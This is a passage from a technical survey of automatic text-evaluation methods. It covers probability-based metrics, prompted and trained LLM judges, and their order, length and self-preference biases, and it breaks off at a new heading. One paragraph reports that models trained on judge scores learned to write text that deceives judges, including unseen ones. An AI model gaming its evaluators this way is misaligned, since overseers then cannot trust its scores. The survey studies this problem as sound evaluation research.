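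Jia and colleagues give the third difference half of the weight and the other two a quarter each. They also weight each token by *e* raised to its probability given the condition, so tokens that were already probable count somewhat more. The logarithm, by contrast, magnifies changes at improbable tokens.

With LLaMA-7B as the judge, FFLM's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings on one set of news summaries, while ratings obtained by prompting the same model had a correlation of −0.01. Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, reached 0.63 with FFLM and 0.18 with the best of several prompts. This extends Hu and Levy's result from grammar to judging, since a small model's probabilities contained information about faithfulness that was missing from its answers. The same may not be true of large models. When prompted, ChatGPT reached 0.50 on those summaries and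 did better than FFLM on a second set with much more condensed summaries.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DeltaScore*, change the response instead of the condition. They damage a story on purpose and subtract the log-probability of the damaged version from that of the original:

DeltaScore = log p(story | prompt) − log p(damaged story | prompt)

The reasoning is that damage lowers the probability of a good story more than that of a bad one. Typing errors, for instance, should make a fluent story much less probable but make little difference to one already full of errors. Xie and colleagues designed nine kinds of damage, each aimed at one quality. They swapped letters to test fluency, for example, and replaced words with their opposites to test logic.

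Matching the damage to the quality did not work as planned. The most reliable method was to shuffle the words, turning "We play badminton every evening" into "badminton every We evening play". Xie and colleagues compared shuffling with plain log-probability for six models, five qualities and two collections of stories, and shuffling agreed better with human ratings in 56 of the 60 comparisons. Replacing words with their opposites did worse than plain log-probability in 27 of the 30 comparisons on short stories, so subtraction alone does not guarantee an improvement.

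Xie and colleagues suggest that shuffling works because it corrects for length and word frequency. The shuffled story has the same words as the original, so rare words lower the probability of both versions, and most of that effect cancels. The remaining difference mainly reflects how well the words fit together.

### Bad text that scores well

Corrections like these are necessary because a worthless text can still be probable. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, looked for such cases with stress tests. They took good human-written text, damaged it in a known way and checked whether the score fell. A metric failed the test if the damaged text scored at least as well as the original.

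He et al. randomly strung together the most frequent four-word sequences from a set of Wikipedia articles, producing nonsense such as "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". Real paragraphs had an average perplexity of 25.6 under GPT-2. The random passages had 18.2 when built from the 100 most frequent sequences and 4.5 when built from the top ten. Lower perplexity means higher probability, so the nonsense scored much better than Wikipedia. GPT-2 relied mainly on the nearest few words, and after "in the middle", the word "of" is almost certain.

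Repetition had a similar effect. Adding ten copies of a paragraph's last four words reduced its perplexity from 21.8 to 15.5, and adding thirty reduced it to 8.1. Repetition could also inflate BARTScore. When a version of BART trained on news summaries was used to score a summary given its source, ten copies slightly lowered the score, but thirty raised it above the original summary's.

Length can distort the score whether the evaluator averages the log-probabilities of the tokens or adds them up. The same version of BARTScore, which uses the mean, gave human summaries an average of −1.38. When He and colleagues submitted the entire source article as its own summary, it scored higher, at −0.37, because a copy is easy to predict and averaging removes the penalty for its length. Using the sum reversed the order, with −166 for the copy and −83 for the human summaries, but a sum favours summaries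 that are too short.

Several metrics also failed to penalise summaries that stopped partway through. A missing ending contains no improbable tokens, so the score of the remaining text may not fall. BARTScore did penalise these summaries when it predicted the reference from the response, but that version failed a test in which He and colleagues reordered sentences.

Other kinds of metric also had blind spots. When He and colleagues cut off more of a summary, BERTScore's precision rose enough to offset the fall in recall, so F1 did not drop. UniEval, which scores a text by the probability that a trained model answers "Yes" to a question about its quality, gave 0.91 to a "summary" that consisted only of statements that it was coherent, consistent and relevant, while the real summaries averaged 0.86. They present the tests as a supplement to correlations with human scores. BLEU passed every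 translation test, although it agrees with people less well than the newer metrics do.

### Favour for related models

A judge gives high probability to the kind of text it would produce, which creates a conflict of interest when it scores its own family. He and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text and had them continue passages. They then measured the perplexity of the continuations under the original GPT-2 models and under OPT-2.7b, a model from a different family. Lower numbers are better:

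| Judge | Text by GPT-2 small | Text by GPT-2 medium | Text by GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21.1 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 23.2 | 17.5 | 19.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 22.9 | 18.6 | 15.0 |
| OPT-2.7b | 24.2 | 19.1 | 17.2 |

Each GPT-2 judge gave the highest score to text from the GPT-2 model of its own size, while the outside judge ranked the largest model first, as researchers would expect. BART and T5 also favoured their own output when He and colleagues used them to score summaries against the source texts, though the bias was weaker when the score used a reference. He and colleagues advise against using a judge to compare systems when only some of them share its base model.

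Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that judges prompted for a verdict also favour text with low perplexity. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that judges overrate probable text and underrate improbable text when evaluating grammar corrections and descriptions of data. It suggests that this might explain why some judges favour their own answers. Including strongly affected examples in the judge's prompt reduced the bias. Probability is one of several influences on a prompted judge's score, whereas it alone determines the score of a probability-based metric.

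### How much the corrections repair

An evaluator's simplest safeguard is to condition the probability on a suitable text, such as the source or a reference. He et al. found that strings of frequent phrases caused no problem in translation or summarisation, probably because the strings were unrelated to the source or reference. Conditioning does not prevent the other failures, since BARTScore rewarded copying and repetition even when it was given a source.

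Subtracting the unconditional log-probability is a more principled reply. It stops rewarding a phrase for being common in general and penalising a name merely for being rare. But the evidence for this step alone is weak. When Jia and colleagues tested FFLM's parts separately on the first set of news summaries, the difference with and without the source correlated with human ratings at only 0.32. The comparison with a copied summary reached 0.60. BARTScore, which subtracts nothing, reached 0.56, although training on similar summaries gave its model an advantage.

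This may be because the subtraction gives a higher score to any name or number that appears in the source. If a summary attributes one person's remark to another person in the same article, both names become more probable given the source, so the mistake may lower the score only slightly. The subtraction also can't make up for knowledge the model lacks. If a false claim is as predictable from the source as the true one, the difference will be just as large.

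Larger models gave better results up to a point. In Xie and colleagues' tests, OPT with 66 billion parameters did slightly better than GPT-3.5 with 175 billion. FFLM did better on every set of summaries when Jia and colleagues increased the model's size from 3 to 7 billion parameters, but a further increase to 13 billion did not consistently help.

Later training matters more for current models, because developers tune nearly all of them on instructions and human feedback. Fu and colleagues found that GPTScore did worse in most settings with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, than with the earlier text-davinci-001. Such tuning may shift a model's probabilities towards the replies it should give and away from the wider range of good text that people write. FFLM was less sensitive to tuning. Its correlations on the first set of news summaries stayed between 0.61 and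 0.63 when it used LLaMA-7B or either of two instruction-tuned versions of that model. Subtraction may help, since some effects of tuning would appear in both terms and cancel.

Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPTScore and FFLM on recent responses, but used an older model, davinci-002, as the judge because later OpenAI models return probabilities only for the tokens they generate. GPTScore did about as well as the best overlap metric on code translation, but on code summaries both GPTScore and FFLM had slightly negative correlations with human scores. Many of the summaries explained the code step by step when the task was to state its purpose. A step-by-step account is easy to predict from the code, so probability-based scoring probably gives high scores to the responses that the human raters marked down.

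## The case for asking the model for a verdict

The main argument for output-based methods is that they can score any quality that someone can describe in words. For example, if a summary of a program should state what the program is for, an evaluator can write that requirement into the judge's prompt. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) has a judge rate conversational replies for "humanness", from 1 for an unnatural reply to 5 for one that seems to come from a person. Comparing embeddings cannot single out that quality.

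Prompting a model for a verdict requires no reference text, although the evaluator may supply one. Any model that follows instructions can be the judge, even if its provider returns only text. The judge can also give a reason for its score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4's judgments to people who had disagreed with them. These people called the judgments reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The explanations were therefore often persuasive, but this does not show that they accurately described how the model reached its verdict.

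### The parts of a judging prompt

A judging prompt has much the same parts as the instructions for a human annotator, as Gao and colleagues point out. A short one for checking summaries might read:

> Rate how faithful the summary is to the article. A faithful summary makes only claims that the article supports. Ignore style and length.
>
> 1 = the main claim is wrong; 3 = the main claim is right, but one detail is unsupported; 5 = every claim is supported. Use 2 and 4 for cases in between.
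>
> Article: The bridge opened in 1932. It had cost twice its budget.
>
> Summary: The bridge opened in 1932 and cost less than planned.
>
> Explain your rating in one sentence. Then write "Rating:" and a whole number from 1 to 5.

A plausible reply is "The date is right, but the bridge cost twice its budget. Rating: 2."

The prompt opens with the task and the criterion. Without the definition of "faithful", the judge might lower the score for dull prose or a missing fact. Describing each mark makes it more likely that a 3 means the same thing for every summary. The prompt has to include the article because the judge can't check faithfulness without the source, though it could judge fluency from the summary alone.

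The last two sentences set the answer format. Marks are the most common choice, but Gao and colleagues also describe judges that answer yes or no or list errors by type. A decoder writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the mark only if it comes first. Yuan, Feng and colleagues report in *BatchEval* (2024) that judges typically do better when they analyse before marking.

A program then searches the reply for "Rating:" and takes the number that follows. This fails if the judge writes "two out of five" or never finishes its explanation. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, found that models that weren't trained on judging data often didn't follow the required format. For a fair comparison, they reran these models until they got a usable score, which they considered impractical for regular use.

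### G-Eval: a form and twenty scores

Writing detailed instructions for every criterion takes time. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) let the model write some of them. The evaluator supplies the task and the criterion, then adds the heading "Evaluation Steps", and the model writes the steps. For the coherence of a news summary, GPT-4's steps were to identify the article's main topic and key points, to check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and to assign a score from 1 to 5.

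The prompt for every summary contains these same steps, followed by the article, the summary and a form with one blank entry, "Coherence", which the judge must fill in with only a score. G-Eval's "chain of thought" is therefore a procedure written in advance. The judge doesn't write any reasoning about the particular summary, so this version of the method doesn't explain its scores.

Liu, Iter and colleagues noticed that one mark, such as 3, often dominated the scores. The judge also tended to give whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many responses tied. To fix this, they weighted each mark by its probability. GPT-4 did not provide probabilities at the time, so they estimated them by drawing 20 replies at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and averaging the marks. If one reply is 2, twelve are 3 and seven are 4, the score is (2 + 36 + 28)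 / 20 = 3.3.

G-Eval's additions helped only a little. On a set of news summaries, the full method's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. The correlation fell to 0.500 without the generated steps and to 0.502 when the judge's mark replaced the average. Asking for a mark from 1 to 5 with no task description, criterion or steps still gave 0.479. Most of G-Eval's agreement with people therefore came from using GPT-4 as the judge, not from the prompt's design.

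### Judging responses side by side

A judge that scores one response at a time may give the same score to two that differ slightly. A pairwise judge can compare them directly and may also declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues used pairwise comparison for MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up. They put both complete conversations into one prompt because the judge sometimes lost track of earlier answers when they split each conversation across two prompts.

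The pairwise prompt in *PopAlign* (2024) tells the judge to write its own answer before reading the candidates closely, and then to choose from a scale that runs from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". The drawback of all pairwise methods is that the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of systems. Six systems form 15 pairs, and 20 form 190.

The answers in the prompt can also mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with pairs of answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six, although it often copied the mistake from the given answers. Having it solve the problem in a separate request, then adding that solution to the judging prompt as a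 reference, reduced them to three.

BatchEval extends comparison to ten responses at once. The judge analyses all ten, then gives each a score, with decimals allowed. The method repeats this for five rounds, regrouping the responses after each one so that every batch mixes good and poor responses. A response's final score is its average over the rounds.

The regrouping matters because averaging only helps if the scores differ. Yuan, Feng and colleagues use a standard identity for the squared error of an averaged score:

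error of the average = average error of the single scores − variance of the single scores

Suppose people give a response a score of 3. If a judge scores it 2 and then 4, each score has a squared error of 1 and the variance is 1, but the average is 3, which matches the human score. If the judge scores it 4 both times, the variance is 0 and averaging leaves the squared error at 1. Repeating an identical prompt tends to produce the same score again, whereas changing the other responses in the batch varies the scores.

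BatchEval's scores for conversational replies had an average Pearson correlation of 0.752 with human ratings, compared with 0.633 for G-Eval. Grouping responses of similar quality reduced BatchEval's correlation to 0.671, while using whole-number scores lowered it by only about 0.01. But performance fell when batches grew too large, and a small Llama 2 model benefited only with batches of two or three. A response's score also depends on the others in its batch, so adding a new system to an evaluation can change the scores of the old ones.

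### Judges that discuss

Human evaluations often use several raters, and *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) imitates this with several copies of one model. Each copy has a different role description and reads what the others have written before it replies. The final verdict is a majority vote for comparisons or an average for marks.

Chan and colleagues tested this on 80 open-ended questions with answers from two chatbots. Discussion raised ChatGPT's agreement with the human verdict from 53.8% to 60.0% and GPT-4's from 61.3% to 63.8%. Individual human annotators averaged 71.7%. The improvement amounts to five more correct verdicts for ChatGPT and two more for GPT-4, and GPT-4's could easily be chance.

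The gain depended on giving the two copies of ChatGPT different role descriptions. When both had the same description, accuracy was 53.8%, no better than a single judge. This fits the identity behind BatchEval, since copies with identical instructions are likely to make the same mistakes. Longer discussions did not help either.

### Training a model to judge

Early prompted judges were mostly large closed models, which raised concerns about cost and about providers changing the model. Prometheus 2 is an open-weight alternative that Kim and colleagues trained specifically for judging. To score a response, it reads the instruction, the response, a reference answer and a rubric that describes each mark from 1 to 5, then writes feedback followed by a mark. The training data cover 1,000 criteria so that users can supply their own.

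Kim and colleagues trained one copy of the base model to score single responses and another to compare pairs. They then merged the two by combining their parameters. In the simplest version, each merged parameter is a weighted average:

merged = *α* × scoring model + (1 − *α*) × comparison model

The merged model handled both tasks and did better than models trained on the two kinds of data together. On one benchmark with human marks, the larger Prometheus 2's marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.555 with the human ones, compared with 0.420 for its base model and 0.679 for GPT-4. Its correlation with GPT-4's marks was higher, at 0.659. GPT-4 had written feedback for the training data, so a judge trained this way may learn GPT-4's scoring tendencies as well as its skill.

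More recent judges learn to reason before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. But a program cannot check whether an opinion about an essay is correct, so Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, built pairs of responses in which they knew the better one. To produce the worse response to an ordinary request, a model altered the request slightly and answered the altered version, which gave a plausible answer to the wrong question. For mathematics, the worse response was a solution with a wrong result.

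The judge writes its reasoning and picks a response, and it earns a reward of 1 if the choice is correct. Nobody grades the reasoning, but during training the judge began to set out criteria, write its own reference answers and recheck its conclusions. On JudgeBench, a collection of difficult response pairs, the 70-billion-parameter version chose correctly in both presentation orders for 60.0% of pairs, compared with 48.6% before training. *JURIST* (2026) applies the same idea to small models that judge code, where running the candidate programs on test cases shows which choice is correct.

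Reasoning may matter less when the judge has suitable training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Qwen3 models of several sizes agreed with a stronger judge. Models that reasoned first generally agreed better, but the gap was much smaller after fine-tuning on the stronger judge's scores.

The difference appeared again when Liu, Yu and colleagues used the judges to train other models. As models trained on the scores of non-reasoning judges got higher marks from those judges, their marks from a stronger judge fell. Models trained with reasoning judges got high marks from the stronger judge too. But some of the trained models had learned to write text that deceives judges, including judges that weren't used in the training.

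All these judges rely on the prompt and what they learned in training, which may not show whether a program runs or whether a medical claim matches current guidance. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that use tools to run code, look up documents or inspect files, and base their verdicts on the results. It reports uneven gains on tests of agreement with preferences. Such tests may contain few cases that need outside evidence.

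### Order

To measure how strongly pairwise judges favour one position, Zheng and colleagues used pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. They showed each pair to the judge in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
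| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

These were hard cases, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, and the judges are from 2023. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. A disagreement counts as a tie, which is a reasonable result for answers of nearly equal quality. Asking twice doubles the number of model calls but removes the advantage of either position. Assigning the order at random needs only one call per pair and works for averages over many pairs, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the effect of order as relatively easy to correct.

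Making the judge itself consistent is harder. Three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made each request four times as expensive. Zheng and colleagues caution that a consistent judge may still be wrong. Whitehouse and colleagues tried to remove the bias through training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its verdict with the order for 44% of pairs with a known correct answer. Ordinary J1 training reduced this to 37%, and rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced it to 29%. The 70-billion-parameter J1 still changed its verdict for 22% of these pairs.

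Scoring each response separately prevents presentation order from affecting the verdict. The 8-billion-parameter J1 model that scored responses this way ranked 54% of pairs correctly and tied 9%, while the best pairwise version of the same size chose correctly in both orders for 44%. This is evidence against the common view that pairwise comparison is always more accurate.

### Length and wording

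Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges reward length alone, using 23 answers that contained lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information and put the rephrased copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. Using a stronger judge therefore solved most of this problem. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that newer judges that read images as well as text were even more susceptible to length than to order.

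*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a common remedy, adjusting scores for length, but the right size of the adjustment is unclear. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias varies between model families, so a correction tuned to one provider's judge may not suit another's. People also tend to prefer longer answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that in the MT-Bench data, answer length correlated strongly with win rate for both human annotators and GPT-4. Some of that preference is probably deserved, because a longer answer can contain more useful information, and a blanket correction would remove that part too. Repeating the padding test with one's own judge is a better guide, because it changes the length without changing the information.

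The wording of the prompt can affect the model's verdicts in ways an evaluator would not expect. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in their prompt, the share of pairs in which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%. Much of its apparent preference for the first position was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A".

Larger changes to a prompt may do less harm. Yuan, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite human-written prompts for judging conversations. The average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.703 to 0.690 for a judge that scored one conversation at a time and rose from 0.750 to 0.762 for BatchEval, which scores them in batches. They conclude that judging in batches makes a judge more robust to wording, but the two averages changed by almost the same amount. J1 also performed about equally well with two different prompts. An evaluator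 can't rule out in advance that wording will affect the results, so the practical safeguard is to use the same prompt throughout a comparison and publish it with the results.

The judge reads the response it is evaluating, so the response's wording can also influence the verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists influences such as references to authorities and claims about what the majority believes. A detailed rubric may reduce the effect of a confident tone, but only if it includes an instruction to check the content.

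### Favour for familiar text

Zheng and colleagues compared how often six models won under different judges. GPT-4's win rate was 10 percentage points higher when it judged its own answers than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and some judges also favoured other models. The researchers concluded that their data were too limited to establish that judges favour their own answers.

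G-Eval's results also suggest that model judges may favor model-written text. Liu, Iter and colleagues used GPT-4 to score news summaries by professional writers and by GPT-3.5. It gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores even when people had preferred the human-written ones. However, the human judgments were a weak standard because the annotators agreed little more than they would have by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 means chance-level agreement).

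One likely cause is that prompted judges prefer probable text, as Stureborg and colleagues found. That preference would also favour people who write like the judge.

As with probability-based scores, the standard remedy for self-preference is a judge from a different family than the models under test. This is especially important when a judge also supplied the training reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls an evaluation circular if it uses the same family of judges as training did, and recommends an unrelated judge or a set of human labels held back for evaluation. An unrelated judge removes direct self-preference, but it may still assign high probability to the same writing because developers train many models on similar text. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, the deceptive text worked on more than one judge, which is another reason to keep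 some human labels.

### What a verdict costs

Tokens give a fairer comparison of cost than prices, which change quickly. Suppose the instructions take 200 tokens, the source 500, and the response and the reference 100 each. A judge needs no reference, so its prompt has 800 tokens. Whitehouse and colleagues' judges wrote 300 to 400 tokens when scoring one response and about 500 when comparing two, so the table uses 400 and 500. For BatchEval, it uses an assumed 100 written tokens per response in each round.

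| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| One embedding comparison | 200 | 0 |
| One mark without reasoning | 800 | 1 |
| One mark with reasoning | 800 | 400 |
| 20 sampled marks without reasoning | 800 | 20 |
| 20 sampled marks with reasoning | 800 | 8,000 |
| BatchEval, five rounds in batches of ten | 3,100 | 500 |
| One pair in both orders, with reasoning | 1,800 | 1,000 |

The figures in the rows for 20 samples are based on the provider charging for the prompt once when a user requests several replies to it. With 20 separate requests, the judge would read 16,000 tokens. When the prompt is charged once, sampling is cheap for a method such as G-Eval, in which the judge writes only a mark, and expensive for a judge that also writes out its reasoning. BatchEval reads more but writes far less than a judge that samples 20 marks with reasoning. In Yuan, Feng and colleagues' tests,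 it cost on average 64% as much as the best competing methods.

The size of the model adds to the difference, because computation per token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. An encoder with 350 million parameters reads 200 tokens for about the same computation that a 70-billion-parameter judge spends on one. On that estimate, one mark without reasoning takes as much computation as 800 embedding comparisons. One mark with reasoning takes as much as 1,200, and 20 marks with reasoning take as much as 8,800. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models with reasoning judges, they needed as many machines to run the judge as to train the model.

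## The case for using the probabilities behind the verdict

Scores that use the probabilities behind a judge's written mark don't fit neatly into the division between embedding-based, probability-based and output-based methods, because that division mixes two questions. One is which quantity the evaluator reads, and the other is whether the evaluator asks the model to judge. Separating them gives a grid:

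| Quantity read | Model not asked to judge | Model asked to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | BERTScore, MoverScore | Probe on a judge's hidden states |
| Probabilities | BARTScore, GPTScore, FFLM | Expected score, probability of "yes" |
| Written text | Ragas, which turns the text into embeddings | Written marks and choices |

BARTScore uses the next-token probabilities of the response's own tokens, while the expected score uses those of verdicts such as "3" and "4". A rare but correct word therefore affects the expected score only if it changes the judge's assessment.

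### The expected score

Suppose a prompt asks for a mark from 1 to 5 and nothing else. At the point where the judge must answer, the evaluator reads the probability of each mark *s* and computes the mean:

expected score = Σ (*s* × p(*s*)) / Σ p(*s*)

Both sums run over the allowed marks. Dividing by the second one corrects for any probability that went to other tokens, such as the word "The". For two responses, A and B, the results might be:

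| Response | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Likeliest mark | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

The two texts tie on their most likely mark, but A has the higher expected score. G-Eval estimates expected scores from 20 sampled replies. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.6, so an average of 20 samples would typically miss the true value by about 0.13 (0.6 divided by the square root of 20). Reading the probabilities gives the exact value in one pass.

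Ties are common with written marks. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges mark pairs of responses for which GPT-4 had already stated a preference. With marks from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave GPT-4's preferred response the higher mark in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same mark in about 42.5%.

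A longer scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores in 67% of comparisons between answers to the same question. GPT-5 could often detect a difference between answers it had tied. A separate set of pairs included 3,662 that it had tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. When GPT-5 saw the two answers side by side, it chose the favoured one 78.5% of the time.

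*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests the expected score most directly. It compares the expected score with the most likely token in several evaluation settings, and the expected score consistently does better. The improvement requires no training and no change to the judge, and it probably comes partly from breaking ties.

The mean does discard some information, since a response with a probability of 0.5 on 3 and 0.5 on 5 gets the same score as one with all its probability on 4. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried risk-averse rules, which penalise the chance of a low mark, and these often improved the results further.

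Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *JudgeMoE* that expected scores usually correlated better with human scores than the most likely score did. They tested five scoring scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each scale performed best on at least one combination. An evaluator with some human scores can use them to choose a scale.

### Contradictory verdicts and TrustJudge

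The same judge can contradict itself when it gives separate marks and then compares responses directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, define two kinds of inconsistency:

- Score-comparison inconsistency occurs when the marks for two responses do not match the judge's direct comparison. For example, a judge gives one response 4 and the other 3 but prefers the second, or gives both a 4 and then prefers one.
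- Pairwise transitivity inconsistency occurs when comparisons among three responses do not fit together. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, or may tie A with B and B with C but not A with C.

To reduce the first kind, TrustJudge has the judge mark on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of five. It normalises the probabilities of these marks so that they add up to one, uses them to calculate a weighted mean mark, and converts that mean back to the original scale. The printed formula for the normalising step exponentiates the probabilities, which would make them more nearly equal. In the five-point example above, A would score 3.24 and B 3.16 instead of 4.2 and 3.8. Exponentiating log-probabilities gives the ordinary expected score, so a reimplementation should use those.

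The table shows the percentage of pairs with a score-comparison inconsistency. The middle column uses a G-Eval-style sum of marks weighted by their probabilities, without normalisation.

| Judge | Written mark | G-Eval-style sum | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 23.2 | 22.6 |

Most of the improvement came from using the probabilities at all, and TrustJudge's refinements added 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. The measure also favours any method that produces fewer equal marks, because it counts a contradiction when the judge gives two texts equal marks and then prefers one of them.

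TrustJudge made more difference to comparisons. The usual procedure shows the judge a pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. Wang, Song and colleagues found that such ties caused most transitivity problems. One version of TrustJudge instead adds the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a 0.55 chance of being better, B 0.40 and a tie 0.05, then gives A 0.30, B 0.60 and a tie 0.10 when the order is swapped. The usual procedure records a tie because each answer wins once. TrustJudge chooses B because the totals are 0.85 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.15 for a tie.

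With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the method reduced the share of five-response sets containing a contradiction from 15.2% to 4.4%, but raised agreement with human-checked verdicts only from 80.4% to 81.6%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, agreement rose more, from 72.1% to 78.9%.

### The probability of "yes"

An evaluator can also ask a single question, such as "Is this a good response?", and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the normalised version:

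yes score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Each term adds up the probabilities of the tokens that express the same answer, such as "yes" and "Yes". If the "yes" tokens have a total probability of 0.6 and the "no" tokens 0.2, the score is 0.75. This score can rank all the responses, whereas a written "yes" or "no" only sorts them into two groups. Gulati and Wunder use it to decide which solutions to mathematics problems a person should check first, although a probe on the same judge's hidden states found more of the errors.

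Girrbach and colleagues compared the probability of "yes" with expected scores and written marks, both on a ten-point scale. The first three columns of results give average accuracy on ten collections of response pairs, with ties in the written marks broken at random. The last three give average Pearson correlations with ratings from people or GPT-4.

| Judge | Pairs: written mark | Pairs: expected score | Pairs: "yes" | Ratings: written mark | Ratings: expected score | Ratings: "yes" |
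|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

For three of the four judges, the expected score was better than a written mark at choosing between two responses and about as good at matching ratings. The probability of "yes" matched ratings less well because most of its values were close to 0 or 1, which lowers a Pearson correlation even if they rank the responses correctly.

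Prometheus 2, which Kim and colleagues trained to write feedback before its mark, scored 66% on pairs using its written marks but failed almost completely with both probability methods. It did not follow prompts that asked for only an answer.

### Overconfident probabilities

A judge's token probabilities may not be calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is that when a calibrated model makes predictions with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* of them are correct. Landesberg checked this on 490 pairs of answers, dividing them into five groups by the token probability that the judge gave to answer A. In the highest group, this probability averaged 0.98, but A was better in only 61% of pairs. In the lowest group, it averaged 0.03, but A was better in 31%. The average error over the five groups was 0.27. The error fell to 0.12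 when Landesberg instead asked the judge to write down the probability that A was better.

Calibration matters less for ranking responses than for deciding how far to trust one verdict. If overconfidence stretches every "yes" score in the same way, the order of the responses stays the same. An expected score combines several probabilities, so overconfidence can change the order. Suppose a calibrated judge gives response C a 0.3 chance of a 2 and a 0.7 chance of a 5, and response D a 0.8 chance of a 4 and a 0.2 chance of a 5. Their expected scores are 4.1 and 4.2. If an overconfident judge squared these probabilities and rescaled them to add up to one, C would score 4.53 and D 4.06, reversing the order.

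*Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* trains a judge to match the spread of human ratings for each response instead of a single correct rating. This requires several human ratings per response, so it loses one advantage of prompting, which needs no training data.

### Finding the token that holds the verdict

The expected score relies on the judge's next token being a mark. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested this with five small open-weight judges and a prompt that asked for exactly one character. On JudgeBench, three Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a permitted letter for 12% to 49% of pairs. In such cases, the relative probabilities of the two permitted letters reflect little more than the position of each response. They favoured the same position in both orders for 89.7% of these pairs, nearly always the first. When the judges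 could write out an answer, that share fell to 47.5%.

The effect on accuracy was usually below one percentage point, because the judges did little better than chance on those pairs whichever way the researchers read the verdict. It matters more to someone measuring a judge's position bias. Normalising can hide a low total probability for the permitted answers, since probabilities of 0.003 for "yes" and 0.001 for "no" become 0.75 and 0.25. The evaluator should check that total before normalising.

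Longer scales can also cause scores to be misread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a Qwen2.5 judge to score text from 0 to 100 and found that the judge's first token was almost always a single digit. Reading only that token would turn a score of 85 into 8. The same problem may explain Qwen3 14B's poor expected scores in the table above, though Girrbach and colleagues attribute them to poor calibration. If the model's "10" begins with the token "1", the best responses would appear to get the worst mark. A scale from 1 to 5 avoids this problem because every mark is one digit.

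### When the judge reasons first

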